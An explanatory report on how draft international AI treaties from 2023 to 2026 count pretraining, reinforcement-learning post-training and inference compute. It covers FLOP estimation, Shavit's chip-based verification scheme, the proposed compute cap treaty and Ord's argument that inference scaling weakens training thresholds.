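# How draft international AI treaties treat post-training and inference compute, 2023 to 2026

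## Training, post-training and inference, and how a treaty can count them

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have been drafting international treaties to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems. Some of these researchers and groups want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. The draft treaties usually limit the compute that goes into building AI. Compute is the amount of calculation that specialised chips carry out for an AI model.

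No state has adopted any of these drafts, and no international agreement in force limits AI compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists compute thresholds from three sets of rules, all domestic or European. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26, and a voluntary British code uses comparable figures. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. All these rules attach duties to large models but do not prohibit training them. The three in *Beyond Training* also do not address what happens after training.

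### Why drafters count compute at all

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more direct than a limit on compute, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wrote one of the drafts, gives this objection and warns that by then it may be too late.

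*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives further reasons for using compute. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much a developer used without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small developers. But the paper calls compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, as does prediction error with capability and capability with danger. MIRI also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow capabilities that once needed about nine times as much compute. Finally, the research linking compute to performance mostly concerns the first stage of training. It is much less certain how much compute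 used later improves a model, and this uncertainty causes much of the difficulty in drafting treaties.

### One set of chips, several kinds of work

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training changes these parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training is any later training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task, a scorer marks them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters.

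All of this can happen on the same machines. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Base training for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Post-training took about nine more days on the same cluster. It began with fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

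The line between base training and post-training is partly a convention. After the main pretraining run, the Olmo developers trained the model further on selected mathematics, code and other material, and then on long documents. They class both steps as base training, but a lawyer applying the definition above could class them as post-training.

### Estimating the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, sets out the usual rules of thumb. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter. Training needs that forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

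- training takes about 6 × N × D operations;
- inference takes about 2 × N operations per token.

In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

The Olmo developers pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The run used 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for 35 days, and each chip achieved a reported 41% of its rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second. That gives about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more, largely because the days include crashes and restarts. The European Commission accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and asks for accuracy within 30%, a smaller margin than the gap between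 these two estimates.

Inference with the same model takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A 10,000-token answer takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 running at its rated speed can do in less than a second. About 1.65 billion such answers would use as much compute as the pretraining run. So although a single answer uses a negligible amount, a popular service can use more compute than the training of its model did.

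### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The current model receives a batch of problems and writes several attempts, or rollouts, at each. A scorer, possibly a program that checks the final answer, marks every attempt. In one common method, the algorithm compares each mark with the average for that problem and adjusts the parameters to make above-average attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. Only the update changes the parameters; writing the rollouts is inference and runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers.

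How much of the work is inference depends on what one measures. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier studies in which rollouts took roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each step. In their own smaller test, rollouts took 49%, or 58% with longer answers. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured energy in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Rollouts took 87% of the energy used to post-train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons at length before answering, excluding the stages it shared with its sister model.

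Rollouts can be a smaller share of the operations than of the time. Writing a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so if the developer trains once on everything the model writes, rollouts make up only a quarter of the FLOP. They exceed half only when more than two-thirds of the output is never used in an update. Some output normally goes unused, because the algorithm has nothing to learn from comparing attempts at a problem that all earn the same score. Rollouts take so long mainly because a model writes its tokens one after another and the longest attempts hold up the rest.

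A treaty that limits reinforcement learning to a number of FLOP without giving a method of counting leaves a great deal open, because different methods can give very different totals. Morrison and colleagues report that the update step for the Olmo reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. By the rules of thumb, the updates took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP and generating the text took at least 1.2 × 10^21, together under half a percent of pretraining. Yet the post-training specific to that model, most of it reinforcement learning, took about 97,000 chip-hours, or about 9% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. An inspector who multiplied those hours by the chips' rated speed would get 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly seventy times the first estimate. The same method overestimates pretraining by less than a factor of four. The choice of method has become more important as developers have put more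 compute into reinforcement learning since late 2024.

### What a drafter has to choose

A limit can apply to the total amount of work chips do, measured in FLOP, or to the rate at which they do it, measured in FLOP/s. In Heim and Koessler's example, an A100, the chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A limit on the total requires someone to know what the chips were doing. A limit on the rate, if it applies to a whole cluster, restricts both training and inference unless the draft exempts one of them.

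Drafters often express speed in H100-equivalents. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the figure the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* uses. The last column below assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, the midpoint of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs.

| Computing speed | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
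|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | about 290 days |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | about 29 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | about 3 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | about 7 hours |

A limit on computing speed alone would slow a patient developer but not stop one. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at their full rated speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At realistic speeds, they would need four to seven years.

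The total also depends on where the count begins. Suppose a second company takes the finished Olmo base model and repeats the reinforcement learning described above. Its work comes to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP if counted as a separate run. A cumulative count adds the compute that went into the base model, for a total of just over 10^24 FLOP. Separate counting is simple, but it lets a developer stop a large run below the limit and call the remainder fine-tuning. Cumulative counting prevents this, but it requires a reliable record of the compute used for every model that anyone builds on. SB 53 counts cumulatively; according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its 10^26 threshold covers pretraining and subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

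In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much compute and that many downstream developers fine-tuned the same base model, so measuring every version would be a heavy burden for little gain. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their argument about burden still has force. Fine-tuning's small share of compute was a sound reason to exclude it at the time, but that reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. EU practice now falls between counting pretraining alone and counting every modification. The EU's 10^25 threshold is cumulative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original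 training compute. For the Olmo model that would be about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Even a cumulative count needs rules about what to include. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, and by the same logic discarded rollouts should count too. The Commission leaves out tests of the finished model, experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of a parent model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). These omissions are large. Morrison and colleagues found that in the Olmo project, 82% of chip-hours went to experiments, failed runs and other development work, and 18% to the final runs.

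A draft must also specify what happens above a threshold. It bans activity above a prohibition threshold and requires a report, an approval, a licence or an inspection above a lower monitoring threshold. Many drafts use both and apply them to different things. A limit on a model still applies when someone else fine-tunes it. A limit on a run lapses when the run ends. A limit on a cluster of chips can be applied without information about any model, so it is the most likely of the three to cover inference, even if the drafter didn't intend it to.

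### The documents and their authors

Some of the texts are drafted as treaties, with numbered articles and definitions. Others are policy plans that include treaty provisions among other measures. The rest are verification studies, which examine how states could check one another's compliance and usually propose neither articles nor a threshold. The texts come from research nonprofits such as MIRI, university centres such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and campaign groups; none of their writers negotiates for a government. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, itself a campaigning nonprofit, compared eight such proposals. Four specify compute thresholds, and the other four concentrate on verification without setting a number. Only one of the eight puts a numerical limit on post-training.

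The verification studies matter to a treaty's wording because training rollouts and running a model for customers look much alike from outside the data centre. A rule that treats them differently is of little use unless someone can tell them apart.

Three questions apply to every draft:

1. What counts as covered training, and in what unit?
2. Does post-training count, and if so, separately or added to the compute of the model it started from?
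3. Does the draft restrict inference, monitor it, or leave it free?

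## 2023: the first drafts limit large training runs

The earliest texts all address large training runs, in which a developer trains a very large model on a large number of chips. In March 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out how governments could verify compliance with agreed rules on such runs. Two draft treaties from the same year set numerical limits on training compute. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* called for thresholds on the compute "used to train any given AI model", and the policy report *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* focused on an agreement to regulate training runs. In a 2023 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed limits on the compute used to run models as well as the compute used to train them.

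### Why the first drafters counted training

In 2023, pretraining took nearly all the compute that went into a language model. Drafters could therefore count only pretraining and get the total almost right, without having to measure every fine-tuned version.

Training also seemed the best point at which to intervene, because a state that stops a large training run prevents anyone from fine-tuning or running the model it would have produced. But limiting training does nothing about models that developers have already trained, and it works only if a model trained below the limit stays reasonably safe whatever people do to it afterwards. That was doubtful even then, given how much post-training could improve a model.

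Large training runs were easier to detect than use of the finished models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, cites the argument that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A pretraining run uses hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks, but a company can serve the finished model from many small groups of chips in different countries, and each group looks like ordinary cloud computing from outside. The detection argument has since weakened. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) points to newer training algorithms that could let developers carry out the largest runs on scattered hardware instead of in a large data centre. Rules on training would then have to catch runs designed to escape registration.

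Drafters considered measures other than training compute. The number of parameters rises with training compute but is harder for outsiders to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI included parameters and expected capabilities in its threshold, while conceding that capabilities are hard to predict. Most proposals settled on training compute, but the level at which regulation begins ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the review by Scholefield and colleagues. The review also records a disagreement over whether to count pretraining alone or to add post-training and inference.

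### Shavit's verification scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed neither a treaty nor a number. (Chinchilla was a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The problem was how a government, or another country, could verify that a developer had kept to whatever rules the parties had agreed. The scheme covers any training run above H FLOP, and the parties would choose H. It works as follows:

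1. Governments track specialised AI chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights (another word for a model's parameters) in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. This is a record of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model, with enough detail to show how the final weights came about.
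4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match the snapshots they find to a transcript.
5. The verifier checks that the transcript is genuine, for example by repeating a short stretch of training from one saved version and comparing the result with the next. The verifier also checks that the run followed the rules.

A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. To hide the run, a developer would have to forge a plausible training history that ended in exactly the weights the chip recorded. Shavit wanted the checks to keep models, data and training settings confidential, and the scheme does not apply to consumer devices. It was more a research programme than a working system, and it still needed, among other things, a new form of "proof of learning", a method of proving that a particular training run produced particular weights.

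Such a scheme suits large runs because a random sample of chips is more likely to include one from a large run than one from a small run. Suppose a country has N chips, an illegal run uses c of them, and every chip in the run has recorded at least one snapshot. If inspectors pick s chips at random, they have about a (1 − c/N)^s chance of missing the run. With 100,000 chips in the country and 1,000 in the run, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching it. If the run uses only ten chips, inspecting 300 would miss it 97% of the time, and inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of all the chips for a 95% chance of catching it.

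This hardly matters for pretraining, because ten H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips could fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on a further billion tokens in about 13 hours. Shavit left both fine-tuning and deployment outside the scheme. It's hard to see how random inspections could have covered small fine-tuning jobs at an acceptable cost.

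The scheme still has to deal with inference, because a chip that serves customers also holds a model's weights, and the firmware records snapshots of them. The developer can account for a snapshot by producing the transcript of the training run that produced the model. The inspector then knows that the model is lawful, but not how much the developer ran it or for what purpose. Verification studies began to address these questions in August 2024.

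Reinforcement learning is training, so a run above H would also need a transcript. Checking it would be harder than for pretraining, where the data exist before the run begins, because in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own data during the run. The developer would have to store the rollouts or give the verifier a way to reproduce them. Chips that only write rollouts could also supply evidence. The weights in their memory change after each update, so a snapshot from one of them should match an intermediate version in the transcript.

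Shavit also considered a developer who splits one large run into several smaller ones. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so a transcript that starts with any other weights reveals earlier training. The verifier can then ask for the earlier transcript and add the compute from both. A treaty could use the same records to count cumulative compute. But the scheme would lose most of its value if dangerous systems no longer needed large-scale training, a dependence that Shavit discusses in an appendix.

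### The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation

Tolga Bilge's 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would limit who may train large models and ban the largest. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, an international body that would also do safety research, could train models using more than 10^23 FLOP. Nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model using more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the laboratory could have matched GPT-4's training compute but not exceeded it by much.

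The limit was tight for everyone else. By the usual rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and a model of that size was small even in 2023. The way post-training is counted matters most for models just below the limit. A company could stop pretraining at 9 × 10^22 FLOP and use another 5 × 10^22 on reinforcement learning. This would put it in the range reserved for the laboratory if the two amounts were added together, but not if they were counted separately. Few developers in 2023 would have used that much compute on post-training, so the ambiguity mattered little at the time.

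### The compute cap treaty

In October 2023, *Taking control*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, recommended that governments prohibit the development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". Companies working above some lower threshold would have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also by Miotti and Wasil, set out the text of a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Its fourteen articles draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's blueprint.

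Article II contains the main obligations. It sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10^21, and it separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence.

| System | Building it | Running or using it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^21 FLOP | No duty under the thresholds | No duty under the thresholds |
| Above 10^21 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
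| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned, as are transfer and possession |
| Human-level AI or superintelligence, at any amount of compute | Banned | Banned |

The treaty restricts inference only by limiting which models someone may run. A company may run a permitted model on any number of chips for any length of time. Miotti's October 2024 plan added limits on the speed of computing clusters.

Article II requires "any entity developing or using" a system in the middle band to show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as third-party audits and information security. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, some forty times the Danger Threshold, so it falls in the band. Read literally, the article would require a dentist's office that used such a model to answer emails to demonstrate compliance. The article is presumably aimed at companies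 that offer models, but it does not distinguish them from their customers.

Article I defines artificial intelligence in six alternative ways but does not define training or development. It defines "compute" as the resources "used to train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models, which includes inference. But Article II sets its thresholds by the compute "required to develop" a system, so compute used to serve customers does not count towards the 10^24 limit.

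The text does not mention fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^23 through reinforcement learning. The phrase "required to develop" supports adding the two, because the second company could not have made its system without the first model, and the total of 1.1 × 10^24 exceeds the 10^24 limit. But Article IV's example of an emergency measure is stopping "a training run" as it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, which suggests that each run is counted separately and neither company breaks the ban. A court could defend either interpretation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a later draft with the same 10^24 ban on training and a separate ban on post-training above 10^23, which the second company would break whether or not the runs are added together.

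The ban on human-level AI offers some protection here because it applies however a developer reaches that level, so it would cover a small model that became dangerous through post-training or heavy use of inference. But the treaty defines "human-level" only as performance across a wide variety of intellectual tasks and provides no test for it. A government could enforce the compute limit with chip records, but to enforce the capability ban it would have to persuade others that a system is that capable.

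Article III provides for a review of the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year and names "new prompting techniques" as one reason why dangerous systems will need less training compute. Prompting changes a model's instructions and leaves its parameters alone, so this is an early acknowledgement that capability can come from the way people run a model. The treaty provides for lowering the training threshold in response, but it does not count inference compute. If the parties cut the threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 after a year, every model trained with an amount of compute between those figures would become illegal to run or even to keep, since Article II bans possession and the text has no exception for existing models. GPT-4 would have been illegal to run or keep from the day the treaty entered into force.

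The treaty's definition of FLOP seems to be a mistake. It covers only single-precision (32-bit) operations, but developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16-bit precision or lower. If the definition were applied literally, the limit would not count most of the operations in the runs it is meant to prevent. A rule for converting between precisions would fix this.

### Objections to the compute cap treaty

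Readers raised several problems when Wasil posted the draft for discussion online. One pointed out that Article V requires states to report "large concentrations of advanced hardware" without saying what counts as large. The definition of advanced hardware is little help, because it covers any chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days, so one chip would be enough. Wasil's post had asked for follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail, and Article V leaves inspection procedures to later negotiation. Inspection procedures can reasonably wait, but states cannot start reporting until they know what size of cluster to report. The later draft from MIRI sets the figure at 16 H100-equivalents.

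The same reader doubted that a promise to share the benefits of safe AI would attract signatures, and suspected that it might deter some countries. Supporters of a treaty tended to expect the opposite. *Urging an International AI Treaty* recommends giving countries access to safe models through APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a model, to weaken their incentive to race. This is also a reason to leave inference unrestricted, because the use of permitted models was what the drafters had to offer in exchange for restraint in training.

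A more basic objection concerned the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that Miotti and Wasil had proposed in their policy paper and would have exempted from the cap. The critic argued that if nobody knows how to control a system above the threshold, it makes no difference who builds it. If the threshold were low enough to be certain of safety, countries would want to exceed it for important projects of their own, but if it were higher, the laboratory's work would be dangerous too. The critic also argued that a ban with no exceptions would be easier to explain to the public than one that exempts a chosen group.

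The treaty does not mention MAGIC, but Article VI provides for a similar international agency. It would research highly powerful systems to learn how to control them, and could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely. Article II binds states and does not specify whether the agency may train above 10^24 FLOP. The case for allowing this is that some control methods may be impossible to develop without the systems they are meant to control, and that a single laboratory has no rival to race against. The critic's point still holds if the main danger is the system itself rather than the race to build it. Bilge's blueprint takes a middle course by giving its laboratory a separate ceiling on training compute, but the laboratory could still improve a finished model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning unless that compute also counted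 toward the ceiling.

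## From late 2024: reasoning models move compute out of pretraining

Treaty drafters in 2023 could be vague about post-training because developers used so little compute for it. That was still true of some large models at the end of 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, and that only 5,000 of them, about 0.2%, went to post-training. But OpenAI had already announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to use those steps well. Developers could now improve a model by using more compute for RL or by letting the finished model write for longer. The 2023 compute cap treaty was ambiguous about RL compute and did not count the compute used to run a finished model.

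### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, contained two charts of accuracy on the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One showed accuracy rising as OpenAI put more compute into RL, and the other showed it rising as the trained model used more compute on each question. Both compute axes were unnumbered, but they were logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

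OpenAI did publish scores. Its earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The parameters of o1 were the same in all three cases. Results in programming were similar. A version of o1 with further training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems when allowed 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

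OpenAI did not explain its training method in detail, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by training the V3 base model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, with RL alone and without human examples of reasoning. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The algorithm then scored each answer by subtracting the average reward of its group of 16 from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Leaving format aside, if four of the 16 answers were correct, each of those four would score +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

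Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The answers became steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, accuracy and answer length both jumped. The two kinds of compute in OpenAI's charts are therefore linked, because RL trains a model to make use of more inference. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this extra inference accounted for most of the gain in the first reasoning models. In one example, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from chains of thought about thirty times as long.

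R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and did two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by RL. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download.

### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers publish how much compute they use for RL, so the table below separates developers' own figures from outside estimates. The estimates for Llama-Nemotron, an NVIDIA reasoning model, come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, and those for o3 and Grok 4 come from Ord. Cursor's disclosure about its coding model, Composer 1.5, is reported second-hand in a vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

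| Model | What the developer disclosed | Post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 chip-hours of post-training | 0.2% of chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 chip-hours, mostly RL | 5.5% of chip-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 chip-hours of RL | Under 1% of FLOP (estimate) |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Ten times the training compute of o1, probably meaning RL | Perhaps 10% (Ord's illustration) |
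| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL "at pretraining scale" | About 100% (estimate from a launch chart) |
| Olmo 3, 32-billion reasoning model (late 2025) | About 97,000 chip-hours, mostly RL | 9% of chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | More compute on RL than on pretraining | Over 100% |

Estimates can be badly wrong, as R1 shows. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20% of V3's pretraining, and generated 2 trillion tokens. The current version of the paper by Guo and colleagues gives enough detail to check this. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, which would total 0.21 trillion tokens if every answer had reached the maximum length. By the usual rules of thumb, generating and training on that many tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of V3's pretraining. The later training of R1 adds to this, but even if the chips had run at full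 16-bit speed for all 147,000 chip-hours, the total would be only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference matters to any draft treaty that sets a limit on post-training near 10^23 FLOP.

As with Olmo, RL's share is higher in chip-hours than in FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their rated speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL, and its appendix uses a lower range for RL.

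A low ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute can also mislead. Before starting RL, NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on reasoning text generated by R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. Both developers needed little RL because other companies had already done much of it when training R1 and o3-mini.

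The best evidence that post-training takes a large share of compute at the frontier is xAI's announcement *Grok 4* (2025). xAI ran RL on its cluster of 200,000 chips, using more than ten times its previous RL compute, but gave no figure in FLOP. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI produced several generations of flagship models without a new pretraining run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also credits more post-training compute, along with a better RL method, for bringing that model level with GPT-5.

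RL's share of training compute rose quickly because it started low. In Ord's illustration, a developer whose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can increase RL compute tenfold and raise total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year and then to grow only as fast as overall training compute, around fourfold a year.

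Ord is also pessimistic about how much further RL will improve models. He measured the slopes in OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would need to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar slope. If this holds, RL will soon become too expensive to scale, and inference will be the main way left to improve results with more compute.

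Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the extrapolation because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because researchers have probably made RL more efficient since o1. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. The 10,000-fold figure does look too uncertain to base a treaty on. The paper also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so heavy inference may not stay expensive for long.

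### The argument that training thresholds no longer work

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (early 2025) argued that this shift could break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. The argument has five steps.

1. A training threshold is useful because training compute indicates how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.
2. Developers are gaining less from larger pretraining runs and are putting more of their new compute into inference.
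3. Inference can substitute for pretraining. Ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining.
4. The substitution continues over large multiples. Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A 10,000-fold increase is then worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform about as well as one trained with 10^27.
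5. The threshold counts only training, so the first model escapes rules that cover less capable ones.

Step 2 relies partly on press reports citing unnamed employees, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If steps 3 and 4 hold, inference can take a small model past a threshold whether or not pretraining keeps growing.

The evidence for step 3 is good where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but weaker elsewhere. People who compared answers for OpenAI preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but not on some language tasks. Treaty drafters would want to know about dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen, and AIME scores are a poor guide to performance on those.

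Step 4 is the weakest. Many methods of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, and Ord accepts that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. He offers o3 as a counterexample, because OpenAI ran it with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and it kept improving. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inference compute.

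Ord's revised version of October 2025 is milder. Ord writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but that they need not be abandoned. He argues that models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those that used the most compute. This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, which is meant to pick out the leading models for closer attention. It helps the compute cap treaty less, because the treaty also relies on models below its thresholds being safe enough to leave alone. Ansari finds a similar view emerging in the research literature, that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own.

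Ord's essay distinguishes inference after deployment from inference during training. A treaty drafter also has to consider a third use, inference inside the laboratory, because each use calls for different wording.

### Inference spent on deployed answers

When a company lets its model work longer on each customer's question or attempt it more times, none of the added compute counts as training. The usual reply is that heavy inference needs many chips, which governments can count, and this is true for mass use. If each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so Ord expects the first very capable models to have a smaller immediate effect than they otherwise would.

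The reply fails for someone who needs only a few answers. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, whose pretraining took about 10^24 FLOP, uses 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Using 100,000 times as much compute on an answer would take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would finish in about 18 hours. No limit on large clusters would prevent this. Ord's revised report makes the same point about a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon and doesn't need to serve customers. Plateaus are the main protection here, and developers are working to remove them.

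Drafters who want to cover deployed inference have a few options, each with drawbacks. Adding inference to the training total would make a model's legal status depend on how each user runs it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. The rule would still apply to the model itself, but someone would have to define that kind of post-training, and he concedes that it makes a clear threshold less clear. A threshold based on capabilities would be more direct, provided evaluators test the model with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A treaty could do the same, but it would then depend on tests done after training, when the model already exists. Limiting a cluster's speed would avoid these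 definitional problems and cover mass use, but it would also restrict harmless services.

### Inference spent inside a laboratory

A developer can also keep a model private and use it for its own research. Rules like the EU's, which apply only once a company places a model on the market, would not yet cover it. Ord warns that outsiders might then not know how capable the best models are, and recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

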